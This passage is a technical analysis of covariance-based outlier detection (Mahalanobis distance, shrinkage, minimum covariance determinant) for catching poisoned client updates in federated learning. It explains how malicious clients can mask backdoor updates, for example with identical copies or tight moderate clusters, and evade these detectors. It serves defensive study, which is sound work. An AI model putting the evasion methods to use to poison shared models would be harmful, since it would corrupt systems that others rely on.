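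With 50 clients and 40 coordinates, the average score is 39.2 and the highest possible score is 48.0. A chi-square threshold set to exclude 2.5% of honest updates, as in the previous section, would be 59.3. No update can reach it, so the server will never exclude anyone. The same happens with 50 clients and 31 or more coordinates.

In small rounds, the limit prevents the test from flagging updates at even fewer parameters. With ten clients, as in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment, the maximum squared distance is 8.1. The 1% chi-square threshold for two parameters is 9.21, so the test can't flag anything even with only two. A server that applied a three-standard-deviation rule to a single parameter would need at least 11 clients to be able to flag any update.

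### The exact distribution of the scores

The chi-square distribution is wrong here because it assumes that the server knows μ and Σ. When the server estimates both from the same updates that it scores, and those updates are honest and Gaussian, each score follows a stretched Beta distribution:

D² · n/(n − 1)² ~ Beta(d/2, (n − d − 1)/2)

A Beta variable lies between 0 and 1, so this form implies the maximum score. The variable's average is d/(n − 1), which is consistent with the average score of (n − 1)d/n.

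Samuel Wilks laid the groundwork for this result in 1963. *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* (Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani, 2011) recounts that he divided the determinant of the covariance matrix without one observation by the determinant with it. A small ratio means that the observation accounts for much of the spread, and each ratio converts directly into a Mahalanobis distance. Later work often cites *Robust Estimates, Residuals, and Outlier Detection with Multiresponse Data* (Gnanadesikan and Kettenring, 1972) for the Beta distribution of the distances.

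For two coordinates, the server can calculate the threshold by hand. The probability that an honest update's scaled score exceeds t is (1 − t)^((n − 3)/2). With ten clients and q = 1%, this gives t = 1 − 0.01^(1/3.5) = 0.732. Multiplying by the maximum score, 8.1, gives a threshold of 5.93 instead of 9.21. To keep the chance of excluding any honest client in the round below 1%, Wilks's method divides q by the number of clients, which raises the threshold to 6.97, still below the maximum. Cerioli and colleagues report that this test's false-alarm rate is very close to the intended rate when the data contain no outliers.

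Published statistical advice has also used the wrong distribution. *Appropriate critical values when testing for a single multivariate outlier* (1996) shows that a previously recommended formula, based on the F distribution, is unsuitable for this test. One of its examples is a clinical dataset with ten patients and five variables. For data of that size, the old formula gives a 5% threshold of about 45, although no patient can score above 8.1. The correct threshold is about 7.2.

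A server can also compare a whole set of scores with the Beta distribution. *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (Doherty, McNicholas and White, 2025) removes the least likely observation, recalculates the distances, and repeats up to a fixed limit. It then chooses the number of removals at which the remaining distances best fit the Beta distribution. This suits a server that doesn't know the poisoned fraction ε. The method classified every point correctly in one simulated example with 1,000 Gaussian observations and 10 outliers, but a federated round has far fewer observations to compare with the distribution.

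The exact threshold restores the false-alarm rate but not the information lost in estimating Σ. With 50 clients and 40 coordinates, the exact 1% threshold is 45.8, while the squared distance averages 39.2 and can't exceed 48.0. Suppose one poisoned update varies like an honest one but is shifted by as much as update B in the previous section (ρ² = 28.8). In 40 dimensions, the server would catch this update about 62% of the time if it knew Σ, but catches it only about 6% of the time when it estimates Σ from the round. In two dimensions, with Σ estimated from the same number of clients, it catches the update more than 95% of the time.

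### Updates left out of the fit

The server could avoid the maximum score by estimating the mean and covariance from one set of updates and scoring others against them. A new update does not affect S, so its score has no upper limit. Atkinson, Riani and Cerioli (2008) state in *Monitoring Random Start Forward Searches for Multivariate Data* that scores of points in the fit range from 0 to roughly n, while scores of points left out follow a multiple of the F distribution, which is unbounded.

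But new updates get scores that are far too high, because S⁻¹ is too large on average even though S is correct on average. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) explains that, for a single variance, underestimates raise the reciprocal by more than overestimates lower it. If the true variance is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the estimates average 1, but their reciprocals, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33.

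For Gaussian data and d below n − 2, the average of the inverse is

average S⁻¹ = (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) · Σ⁻¹

With 50 updates in the fit and 40 coordinates, the factor is 49/8, or about 6.1. An honest new update should score 40 on average, but it averages about 40 × 6.125 × 1.02 = 250, where the 1.02 comes from the error in the estimated mean. At d = 48 the denominator reaches zero and the average score becomes infinite.

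The chi-square threshold of 59.3 is therefore too high for the 50 updates that the server used to estimate S, and it excludes none of them. It is too low for new updates, and it excludes 99.7% of the honest ones. Under the exact F distribution, the correct threshold for new updates is about 650.

Hartlap and colleagues recommend multiplying S⁻¹ by (n − d − 2)/(n − 1), which makes it correct on average as an estimate of Σ⁻¹. *Putting the Precision in Precision Cosmology* (2012) adds that this is the only unbiased estimate. The correction lowers the average score of an honest new update to 40.8, but the scores still vary almost three times as widely as they would if the server knew Σ, and about 16% of them exceed 59.3. The correction multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of the clients.

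Leaving out each client in turn doesn't improve the ranking either. Let T² be a client's squared distance when the server estimates the mean and covariance from the other n − 1 updates. If those updates are enough to give an invertible covariance matrix, the ordinary score is

D² = (n − 1)²/n · a/(1 + a), where a = (n − 1)T² / (n(n − 2))

D² always increases with T², approaching a maximum, so both scores rank the clients in the same order. A client with a very large T² has a D² just below that maximum. Leaving clients out makes extreme updates easier to see on a chart, but with the exact thresholds the two methods exclude the same clients.

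### Why the smallest variances come out too small

The inflation comes mainly from the smallest eigenvalues of S. The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest sample variance in any direction, so its direction is one in which the round's updates happened to vary little. It is therefore below the smallest true variance on average. The largest eigenvalue is too high on average for the same reason.

Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the size of this distortion in 1967. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents their result for data with a true variance of 1 in every direction. As n and d grow with the ratio γ = d/n fixed below 1, the eigenvalues of S spread over the range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)² instead of settling at 1, and the average of their reciprocals approaches 1/(1 − γ).

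| Updates per coordinate (n/d) | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Average inflation of the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 0.01 | 3.59 | 5 |

The last row has the same ratio as 50 clients and 40 coordinates, for which the exact inflation is 6.1. At this ratio, the largest eigenvalue is more than 300 times the smallest, although all the true variances are equal. In directions with eigenvalues near the smallest, an honest new update's squared deviation counts about 90 times as much as it should. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) calls the sample matrix "an untrustworthy estimator" when the sample size is of the same order as the number of variables.

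Real updates vary much more in some directions than in others, but this does not reduce the inflation. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, so whitening the updates with the true Σ before estimating S would leave every score unchanged. The whitened updates have a true variance of 1 in every direction, so the table applies, and for Gaussian updates the inflation depends only on n and d.

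The distortion is worst in directions where honest clients vary little, which is where poisoned updates should stand out. With few clients, the server can't reliably identify those directions, because a low estimated variance may reflect either a real regularity in honest training or chance in a single round.

A server that requires at least ten updates per coordinate can compare 50 clients in only five coordinates. One way to raise n is to collect more vectors from each client. *Covariances for Free* (2024) does this in a different setting, where the server estimates the covariance of a network's internal features from averages that clients send. With few clients relative to the number of features, that estimate may be too unstable to invert reliably, so each client sends several averages over different parts of its data. Malicious clients would also send several vectors, so the poisoned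 fraction would stay the same.

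## Regularised and simplified covariance estimates

A server with fewer clients than parameters can still get an invertible covariance matrix by assuming something about the variation it could not measure. Ridge regularisation assumes some minimum variance in every direction, and shrinkage pulls all the variances towards their average. Diagonal and block-diagonal estimates assume that most correlations are zero. Any of these can break the tie between clients' scores, but the reliability of the resulting ranking depends on how well the assumption holds.

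### Ridge

Ridge replaces S with S + λI, where λ is a positive number that the server chooses. This keeps the eigenvectors of S and adds λ to each of its eigenvalues s₁, …, s_d, so the squared distance becomes

D² = (v₁ᵀ(x − x̄))² / (s₁ + λ) + … + (v_dᵀ(x − x̄))² / (s_d + λ)

No denominator is zero any more, and deviations in directions that the pseudo-inverse ignored now contribute to the score. The fourth client in the previous section, which scored 0 after changing an otherwise unused parameter by a million, would score 10¹²/λ.

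*Federated Learning with Reservoir State Analysis for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the same technique. Its clients send covariance matrices, and the server sums them, adds a multiple of the identity matrix and inverts the result. However, the system scores time-series data, not client updates.

The choice of λ matters a great deal. Suppose six clients send updates with seven parameters. For the first parameter, five honest clients send −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, and a poisoned client sends 0. Each client also changes one parameter that no other client changes, by 1 if it is honest and by 3 if it is poisoned. The table gives the squared ridge distances.

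| λ | Honest, 0 | Honest, ±5 | Honest, ±10 | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| 0.02 | 3.80 | 3.85 | 3.98 | 4.11 |
| 0.2 | 2.15 | 2.40 | 3.14 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 2.18 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Squared Euclidean distance | 1.06 | 26.1 | 101.1 | 6.39 |

When λ is near zero, every client gets the same score, (n − 1)²/n. A large λ gives the Euclidean ranking, which puts four honest clients ahead of the poisoned one. The poisoned client ranks first only if λ is below about 1.2, and it leads by a useful margin only if λ is also not too small. A large λ is a poor choice in general because Euclidean distance becomes meaningless in high dimensions, as Huang (2023) reports in *Multi Metrics Adaptively Identifies Backdoors in Federated Learning*.

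Ridge also removes the scale invariance of the Mahalanobis distance. If the server multiplied one parameter by 1,000 in every update, λ would become negligible relative to that parameter's variance but have the same effect on the others, so the scores would change.

### Scores from a table of inner products

The server can calculate ridge scores without building a d × d matrix. Let X again be the matrix with the n deviations as its rows, and let K = XXᵀ. K has n rows and n columns, and its entry for clients i and j is the inner product of their deviations (the sum of the products of matching entries). For any positive number c,

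X(XᵀX + cI) = (XXᵀ + cI)X

because both sides equal XXᵀX + cX. Multiplying by the inverse of each bracket, on its own side, gives

(K + cI)⁻¹X = X(XᵀX + cI)⁻¹

Since S = XᵀX/(n − 1), setting c = (n − 1)λ and multiplying by Xᵀ on the right turns the matrix of scores into

X(S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ = (n − 1)(K + (n − 1)λI)⁻¹K

The n scores are the diagonal entries. Both ends of the table follow from this formula. As λ goes to zero, (K + (n − 1)λI)⁻¹K approaches the projection P from the previous section, whose diagonal entries are all equal. As λ grows, K becomes negligible inside the bracket and the scores approach the diagonal entries of K divided by λ. The diagonal entries of K are the squared Euclidean distances from the mean.

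To get K, the server computes the inner product of every pair of raw updates, then subtracts each row's mean and each column's mean and adds back the overall mean. For 50 updates with 11 million parameters, this takes 1,275 inner products, or about 14 billion multiplications, far fewer than inverting a d × d matrix requires.

A ridge score is always below (n − 1)²/n, because adding λ reduces each term of the pseudo-inverse score. If the poisoned client in the example sent 30 instead of 3, its score at λ = 0.2 would rise from 3.69 to 4.16, just under the ceiling of 4.17. A chi-square threshold is therefore still useless for the updates used to fit the covariance, and the Beta distribution no longer applies. Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions*, say that deriving the right distribution is delicate even for simple shrinkage.

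### Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, proposed a way to choose the amount of regularisation from the data. Their estimate is a weighted average of S and a much simpler matrix:

Σ̂ = ρmI + (1 − ρ)S

Here m is the average of the variances on the diagonal of S, and the weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. The estimate pulls every eigenvalue towards m, which raises the ones that are too small and lowers the ones that are too large. Apart from a constant factor, which doesn't affect the ranking, it equals the ridge estimate with λ = ρm/(1 − ρ).

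The best ρ minimises the expected squared error of Σ̂, summed over all entries of the matrix. Ledoit and Wolf proved that this weight is the expected squared error of S divided by the expected squared distance between S and mI. Both depend on the unknown Σ, so they estimate them. If ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and S has divisor n, as in their formula, then

ρ = β²/δ², with δ² = ‖S − mI‖² and β² = (1/n²) · Σᵢ ‖(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ − S‖²

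where Σᵢ denotes a sum over the clients, and β² is capped at δ². Each client's deviation, multiplied by its own transpose, is a one-client estimate of the covariance matrix. If these estimates disagree widely, S is unreliable and ρ is large. The server can calculate every quantity in the formula from K.

The optimal weight also equals the fraction of the expected squared error that shrinkage removes. *The Power of (Non-)Linear Shrinking* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2022) reviews simulations in which the shrinkage estimate was more accurate than S in every scenario, and the large-sample theory already fitted well with 20 observations of 20 variables.

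Federated updates are far outside that range, and the review states that the research behind it does not cover dimensions vastly larger than the sample size. By a rough calculation for Gaussian updates, the optimal ρ/(1 − ρ) is about (1 + r)/n when r is much smaller than d. Here r is the effective number of directions in which honest updates vary, defined as the square of the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ divided by the sum of their squares. The problem is that the resulting λ is only about (1 + r)/d times the average non-zero eigenvalue of S.

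Xie and colleagues studied a network with 4.3 million parameters. For that network, r is far below 2,500, so λ would be less than about 0.06% of the average non-zero eigenvalue, and the scores would again be almost equal. Shrinkage towards mI can help when a server compares clients in a few dozen coordinates, but it does little when the server compares whole updates.

### A good covariance estimate can be a poor detector

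Even with only a few coordinates, the weight that minimises covariance error may not be the best one for finding poisoned updates. In the six-client example, the Ledoit–Wolf formula gives ρ = 0.21, equivalent to ridge with λ of about 2. At that value, the two honest clients that sent ±10 each score 2.18, while the poisoned client scores 1.81. With λ = 0.2, the poisoned client would have scored highest.

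The formula works poorly here because covariance error and distance depend on different eigenvalues. The non-zero eigenvalues of S in the example are 50.2, 1.5 and 0.2, the last occurring three times. An error of 1 adds the same amount to the squared covariance error whether the true variance is 50 or 0.2. But raising a variance from 50 to 51 changes that direction's contribution to the distance by only 2%, while raising it from 0.2 to 1.2 divides the contribution by six. The squared-error criterion therefore allows large relative errors in the small variances, which matter most for detection.

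However, some caution about small variances may be justified. Ledoit and Wolf point out that the eigenvectors of S are also wrong, so the direction with the smallest sample variance isn't the one with the smallest true variance. The best eigenvalues to pair with these eigenvectors are closer together than even the true eigenvalues.

Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the eigenvectors of S but adjusts each eigenvalue separately, whereas ridge and linear shrinkage adjust all the eigenvalues by one rule with at most two parameters. *High-Dimensional Covariance Shrinkage for Signal Detection* (2021) gives conditions under which, as n and d grow in proportion, Ledoit and Wolf's nonlinear shrinkage detects at least as many signals as any other admissible shrinkage estimate with the same false-alarm rate. *An Improvement on the Hotelling T² Test Using the Ledoit-Wolf Nonlinear Shrinkage* (2022) replaces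 ridge with Ledoit and Wolf's method in a test based on the Mahalanobis distance.

Robinson and Latimer instead derived a rule that directly maximises the share of anomalies detected. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, it detected up to 50% more anomalies than the leading linear and nonlinear alternatives, on simulated and real data. Their main theory requires fewer coordinates than observations, a clean reference set, and an anomaly whose shift is drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. In poisoning, an attacker chooses the shift, so the optimality result doesn't apply. It still confirms that the best shrinkage depends on what the server is trying to detect.

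Anomalies in the training samples can matter more than the choice of covariance formula. *Robust Shrinkage Estimation of High-dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2010) compared estimates for an intrusion detector with 182 variables and 200 training samples. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage did nearly as well as a robust estimate when the training samples contained no anomalies, but anomalies distorted it more easily than the robust estimate.

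### Keeping only the variances

A diagonal estimate keeps the variances in S and sets every covariance to zero. The squared distance is then a sum of squared z-scores, one for each parameter:

D² = (x₁ − x̄₁)²/S₁₁ + … + (x_d − x̄_d)²/S_dd

With a diagonal covariance matrix, the server needs to store only d variances, one per parameter. It can estimate each variance from a few clients, however many parameters there are, and the score doesn't depend on the units of each parameter. The score is still sensitive to changes in parameters that honest clients seldom update, which is where the Neurotoxin attack places its backdoor.

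A diagonal estimate discards all correlations. In the earlier two-parameter example, both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9. Update A, (2, 2), has a diagonal score of 4 + 4 = 8, and update B, (1.2, −1.2), has a diagonal score of 1.44 + 1.44 = 2.88. With the full covariance matrix, their scores were 4.21 and 28.8. B breaks the honest pattern, but the diagonal score ranks it below A and far below the 1% threshold of 9.21. About 2.9% of honest updates also exceed this threshold, rather than the intended 1%, because correlated parameters tend to be extreme together.

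A compromise is to shrink S towards its own diagonal instead of towards mI. JuliaHub's software manual *Linear shrinkage estimators* describes this target as very common. This shrinkage leaves the variances unchanged and multiplies every covariance by 1 − ρ. If the correlation after shrinkage is r, the squared distances in the example are 8/(1 + r) for A and 2.88/(1 − r) for B.

| Weight on the diagonal (ρ) | Remaining correlation | D² of A | D² of B |
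|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 4.21 | 28.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 4.65 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 5.52 | 5.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 8.00 | 2.88 |

A weight of 0.2 removes almost two thirds of B's score, and a weight of 0.5 is enough to put A ahead.

Diagonal scores have a further weakness in small rounds. If only one client changes a parameter, its squared z-score for that parameter is the maximum possible, 48.0 with 50 clients, however small the change. With 11 million independent Gaussian parameters, honest clients' scores have a standard deviation of about 4,500, so a client would have to be the only one to change each of roughly 300 parameters to stand out by three standard deviations.

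Honest clients can get high scores by accident. In a word-prediction model that stores 100 parameters for each word, this would happen to a client whose user typed three words that nobody else typed. A parameter that no client changed has zero variance, so the server must also drop it or set a minimum variance.

Ledoit and Wolf warned in 2004 against imposing a structure such as a diagonal matrix without evidence for it, because the result may differ greatly from the true covariance matrix. The warning applies to client updates because the data alone can make parameters vary together, as in the linear model discussed earlier.

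### Blocks and layers

A block-diagonal estimate divides the parameters into groups, keeps the covariances within each group and sets those between groups to zero. Inverting it means inverting each block separately, so the squared distance is the sum of the squared distances in the blocks. B's score stays at 28.8 if the two parameters in the example of A and B are in the same block, and falls to 2.88 if they are in different blocks.

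The layers of a neural network are natural blocks, but most layers have far more parameters than a round has clients. With the pseudo-inverse, every client would get the same score, (n − 1)²/n, in each such layer, so the scores summed over these layers would also be the same for every client. Layer-wise estimates therefore need ridge or shrinkage inside each block.

The server can do this with one n × n table of inner products per layer, which takes no more multiplications than a single table for the whole model. It can also set a different λ for each layer, which removes part of the dependence on units.

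Much smaller blocks avoid the need for regularisation. With 50 clients, a block of five parameters has ten updates per parameter, enough for a fairly stable inverse. But a model with 11 million parameters would have 2.2 million such blocks. The server would have to decide which parameters to group without knowing their correlations, and an attacker could confine the unusual pattern to correlations between blocks, which the block-wise distances ignore.

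### Scaled distances in federated learning

Two defences show what scaling does in practice, though both scale a few summary features of each client instead of the parameters. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, introduced FLForensics, which looks for the malicious clients after someone has found an input that the deployed model misclassifies. The server uses stored updates to calculate how much each client pushed the model towards the attacker's label on that input, and calculates the same influence for a random input. A clustering algorithm then groups the clients by these two values.

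Before clustering, FLForensics divides each coordinate by its range, the difference between the highest and lowest values among the clients. This resembles a diagonal covariance estimate with the range in place of the standard deviation. In one experiment reported by Jia and colleagues, malicious clients shared clusters with honest ones under plain Euclidean distance but formed separate clusters under the scaled distance.

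The comparison is a single illustration and gives no error rates for the unscaled version. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the full FLForensics method classified every client correctly in two of three attacks on CIFAR-10 and 98% of clients in the third. Those results also depend on a later step that uses the relation between the coordinates. Honest clients with many examples of the attacker's label have a high influence on both inputs, and other honest clients have a low influence on both. Malicious clients break this pattern, much as update B breaks the pattern between two parameters, because they have a high influence only on the misclassified input. FLForensics detects this by comparing the ratio of the two influences, since the scaled distance ignores their correlation.

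Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, scale client features by statistics that a minority of attackers can't easily move. Their defence, FeRA, runs each client's model on 64 examples held by the server and measures how its internal representations differ from the global model's. It uses the variance of these differences along their main direction and their overall size as features. FeRA subtracts the median from each feature and divides by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. It then adds the results with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and treats low totals as suspicious, because backdoored clients had unusually uniform representations in the paper's experiments.

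FeRA cut the average success rate of the Neurotoxin attack from 91.7% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 with non-IID clients, whose data come from different distributions, while main-task accuracy fell from 87.9% to 86.1%. These figures are for the whole defence, which also compares clients' parameters by cosine similarity, so they don't isolate the effect of scaling.

FeRA also tests one feature on its own, flagging a client if its variance feature exceeds the median by more than six times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of the clients from the median). Adding this rule to the rest of the defence cut the success rate of a backdoor attack called Anticipate from 95.5% to 1.8%.

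FeRA's weighted sum still ignores correlation. Obioma and colleagues note that its two features are moderately correlated among honest clients and that this correlation breaks down when attackers try to evade one of them. A client that is 1 unit above the median on the first feature and 1.5 units below it on the second gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, the same total as a client at both medians. A Mahalanobis distance on the same two features would give the off-median client a higher score.

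## How poisoned updates distort the covariance estimate

Ridge, shrinkage and diagonal estimates all start from the sample covariance S, which the server calculates from every update it receives, including the poisoned ones. A group of similar poisoned updates raises the variance in the direction that separates it from the honest updates, and the Mahalanobis distance then divides by that variance. Statisticians call this masking, where outliers distort the estimated mean and covariance until they no longer look like outliers. Robust estimates counter it by fitting the covariance to updates that are probably honest, but they need many more updates than coordinates.

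### Masking

Suppose a fraction ε of the updates are identical copies of μ + Δ, and the rest are honest, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Suppose also that there are enough clients for chance errors to be negligible. The mean of all the updates is then μ + εΔ. Each poisoned update deviates from it by (1 − ε)Δ. Honest updates deviate from it by −εΔ on average, in addition to their own variation. The pooled covariance is therefore

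(1 − ε)(Σ + ε²ΔΔᵀ) + ε(1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ = (1 − ε)Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The matrix ΔΔᵀ has variance only along Δ, so the poisoned updates inflate the covariance in the direction that could reveal them. If the poisoned updates also vary among themselves, this adds their own covariance, multiplied by ε, to the estimate.

The score of a poisoned update follows from a standard result, the Sherman–Morrison formula. For any invertible covariance matrix A and positive number c,

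Δᵀ(A + cΔΔᵀ)⁻¹Δ = a/(1 + ca), where a = ΔᵀA⁻¹Δ

Here A = (1 − ε)Σ and c = ε(1 − ε). Let ρ again be the Mahalanobis length of the shift Δ, measured with the honest covariance. Then a = ρ²/(1 − ε) and ca = ερ². Since the poisoned deviation is (1 − ε)Δ, the last step is to multiply by (1 − ε)²:

D² of a poisoned update = (1 − ε)ρ² / (1 + ερ²)

For a small shift, the score is close to ρ². As the shift grows, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so the score approaches (1 − ε)/ε but never exceeds it.

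With ε = 10%, the ceiling is 9. The average score over all updates is always d, so if d = 10, the honest updates must average (10 − 0.1 × 9)/0.9 = 10.1. An attacker who controls a tenth of the clients can thus send an arbitrarily large change and still score below the average honest client. The five identical copies among 50 clients in an earlier example, which scored 8.8, had reached this ceiling. (The figure is slightly below 9 because S has the divisor n − 1.)

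The upper limit on the poisoned clients' scores falls below the average score of all clients when the poisoned fraction ε exceeds 1/(d + 1), where d is the dimension of the updates. That takes more than a third of the clients when d = 2, but only about 3% when d = 32. Removing the highest-scoring clients and recalculating the covariance doesn't help then, because the first clients removed are honest, which raises ε.

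The two-parameter example shows masking. The table gives the score of update B, (1.2, −1.2), when a fraction ε of clients send it, and the score of update A, (2, 2), when one of the many honest clients sends it.

| Poisoned fraction ε | D² of B | Ceiling for B | D² of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 28.8 | – | 4.21 |
| 5% | 11.2 | 19 | 4.46 |
| 10% | 6.68 | 9 | 4.76 |
| 20% | 3.41 | 4 | 5.48 |

The 1% threshold is 9.21, so the server misses B once a tenth of the clients send it. At 20%, B ranks below A.

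Masking also occurs in data that nobody has manipulated. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, used measurements of 13 constituents in 59 Italian wines. The Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the wines with the ordinary mean and covariance, but seven stood out clearly with a robust estimate. A few outlying wines also made malic acid and proline appear negatively correlated, with an ordinary correlation of −0.37 but a robust one of 0.10.

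### The minimum covariance determinant

The robust estimate in the wine example was the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. It finds the h most tightly clustered of the n updates and estimates the mean and covariance from those. The number h is usually between half and three quarters of n.

The determinant of a subset's covariance matrix, which equals the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, measures how tightly the subset is clustered. *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) explains that the determinant corresponds to the volume of the ellipsoid around the data. Distant outliers enlarge this ellipsoid, so the subset with the smallest determinant tends to exclude them.

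Checking every subset is impossible in practice, because 50 clients and h = 28 give about 89 trillion subsets. The FastMCD algorithm instead starts from many small random subsets of d + 1 updates each. It calculates each subset's mean and covariance, scores all n updates by their Mahalanobis distance, and keeps the h closest. It then refits the mean and covariance to those h updates and repeats the selection. Hubert and colleagues give a theorem showing that refitting to the h closest updates never increases the determinant. The algorithm takes two such steps from every starting subset, continues with the ten best results until they stop changing, and keeps the one with the smallest determinant.

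The starting subsets are small so that at least one of them should contain no poisoned updates. If ten of 50 clients are malicious and d = 5, a random subset of six updates is clean 24% of the time, compared with about once in 16,000 draws for a random subset of 28.

The h tightest updates vary less than the honest updates as a whole, so the algorithm scales up their covariance by a factor that corrects for this when the data are Gaussian. It then scores all the updates again, drops those above the 97.5% chi-square threshold, and calculates the final mean and covariance from the rest. *RobPy* (2024), a paper on a Python package for robust statistics, notes that practitioners almost always include this reweighting step.

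Suppose seven honest clients send −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 for a single parameter, and three malicious clients each send 20. The ordinary mean is 5.9 and the variance is 98.5, so each poisoned update has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2.0, below the flagging threshold of 5.02.

With h = 6, the subset with the smallest variance is −2 to 3, with mean 0.5 and variance 3.5. A correction factor of 4.66 raises the variance to 16.3. The poisoned updates now score 23.3 and the honest ones at most 1.2, so the algorithm drops the poisoned updates and refits to the seven honest ones. The variance of those seven is 5.8, which gives the poisoned updates a score of about 70 before a final small correction.

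A tight cluster of poisoned updates can reverse this outcome if it is closer to the honest updates. If the malicious clients send 4 instead of 20, the tightest six updates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, with mean 3 and variance 1.6. After correction, the honest client that sent −4 scores 6.6 and the malicious clients each score 0.1, so the algorithm drops an honest update and keeps every poisoned one. The MCD treats the tightest group as honest, and malicious clients can get into that group by sending copies of one moderate update.

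### Breakdown and the number of clients

Statisticians measure the robustness of an estimate by its breakdown value, the smallest fraction of the data that an attacker must replace to make the estimate useless. A covariance estimate becomes useless when the attacker can make its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large or its smallest arbitrarily close to zero. A single update can make the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance arbitrarily large. According to *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008), no estimate that behaves consistently under linear changes of coordinates can have a breakdown value above 50%.

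The MCD comes close to that limit if there are far more updates than coordinates. For data in which no more than d points lie on a common hyperplane, Hubert and colleagues give its breakdown value as the smaller of (n − h + 1)/n and (h − d)/n. The first expression applies because, if more than n − h updates are poisoned, every subset of h updates includes at least one of them. The second covers an attacker who places updates on a hyperplane through d honest ones. If h updates lie on that hyperplane, their covariance determinant is zero and the algorithm selects them.

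With 50 clients and five coordinates, the best choice is h = 28, and an attacker needs 23 clients to break the estimate. With 20 coordinates, the best choice is h = 35, and 15 clients are enough. Both numbers are high for a realistic attack. But the breakdown value only rules out unlimited damage, and a smaller group can still distort the estimate, as in the example with three copies of 4.

The method also fails when h is not greater than d. The covariance matrix of every subset then has a determinant of zero, for the same reason that S has no inverse when there are too few clients, so the method can't choose the subset with the smallest determinant. Hubert and colleagues state that n must be greater than 2d and recommend more than 5d, which would limit a server with 50 clients to nine coordinates.

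The MCD's robustness makes it less accurate than the sample covariance when no updates are poisoned. With h near n/2 and two coordinates, the unweighted MCD estimates variances with 6% efficiency, so it needs about 17 times as many updates as the sample covariance for the same precision. Reweighting raises the efficiency to 45.5%, and with ten coordinates it raises it from 20.5% to 82%. These figures are for large samples. In small samples, the usual chi-square threshold often flags too many honest updates, and Hubert and colleagues suggest using an F distribution instead.

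A regularised version, the minimum regularized covariance determinant, also works with fewer updates than coordinates. It chooses the subset H of updates that minimises the determinant of ρT + (1 − ρ)Cov(H), where T is a fixed target matrix and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. This mixture always has an inverse. Hubert and colleagues report good simulation results in up to 1,000 dimensions. For whole updates with millions of parameters, though, the scores would depend mostly on the target matrix, as they do with ordinary shrinkage.

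### The elliptic envelope in the SHERPA project

Robust distances are practical when the server has many clients and can describe each with a few numbers. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020) describe such a case at the security company F-Secure in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, a report for the EU-funded SHERPA project. The detector was an elliptic envelope, which fits an ellipse around data assumed to be roughly Gaussian and flags points outside it. The version in the scikit-learn library fits the ellipse with the minimum covariance determinant (MCD).

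The protected model was a table of counts rather than a neural network. Each client counted how often one program on its computer started another, and the server added up the counts to identify which launches were rare and therefore suspicious. An attacker could make a malicious launch look normal by reporting it many times, or by reporting many other rare launches so that the malicious one no longer stood out.

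Marchal and colleagues summarised each client's table in 18 features, two for each of nine levels of launch rarity: the level's share of the client's launches and the share of its most frequent pair of programs. Patel (2021) explains in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* that the team had many benign tables but no examples of real attacks. They therefore trained the detector on benign tables alone. They chose the elliptic envelope over two alternatives because it was simple and less sensitive to its settings.

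The team simulated both attacks on five pairs of programs, each time poisoning 1,000 of 3,149 clients' tables. The envelope flagged all 1,000 in each of the ten tests. When the team split the first attack across 5 to 50 clients, which made each table less conspicuous, the envelope missed only one poisoned table. Taking the median of the clients' counts failed against most of the split attacks, because at most five honest clients had reported each targeted launch and a few attackers could outnumber them.

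The main setting was the contamination value, the share of the training data that the algorithm excludes from the fit as abnormal. At 5%, the envelope flagged 6.1% of later benign tables, and at 0.1% it flagged 0.1%. Marchal and colleagues used 5% against the first attack and 0.1% against the second. In a three-month trial with over 40,000 tables a day, an envelope set to 0.1% discarded 0.05% to 0.2% of each day's tables without retraining.

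These conditions were much easier than those in a typical federated round. The main tests used 18,291 tables from the week before as training data, about 1,000 per feature. Because the fit did not include the attacked round, the poisoned tables could not mask themselves. The simulated attackers also did not try to stay inside the ellipse.

### SPECTRE

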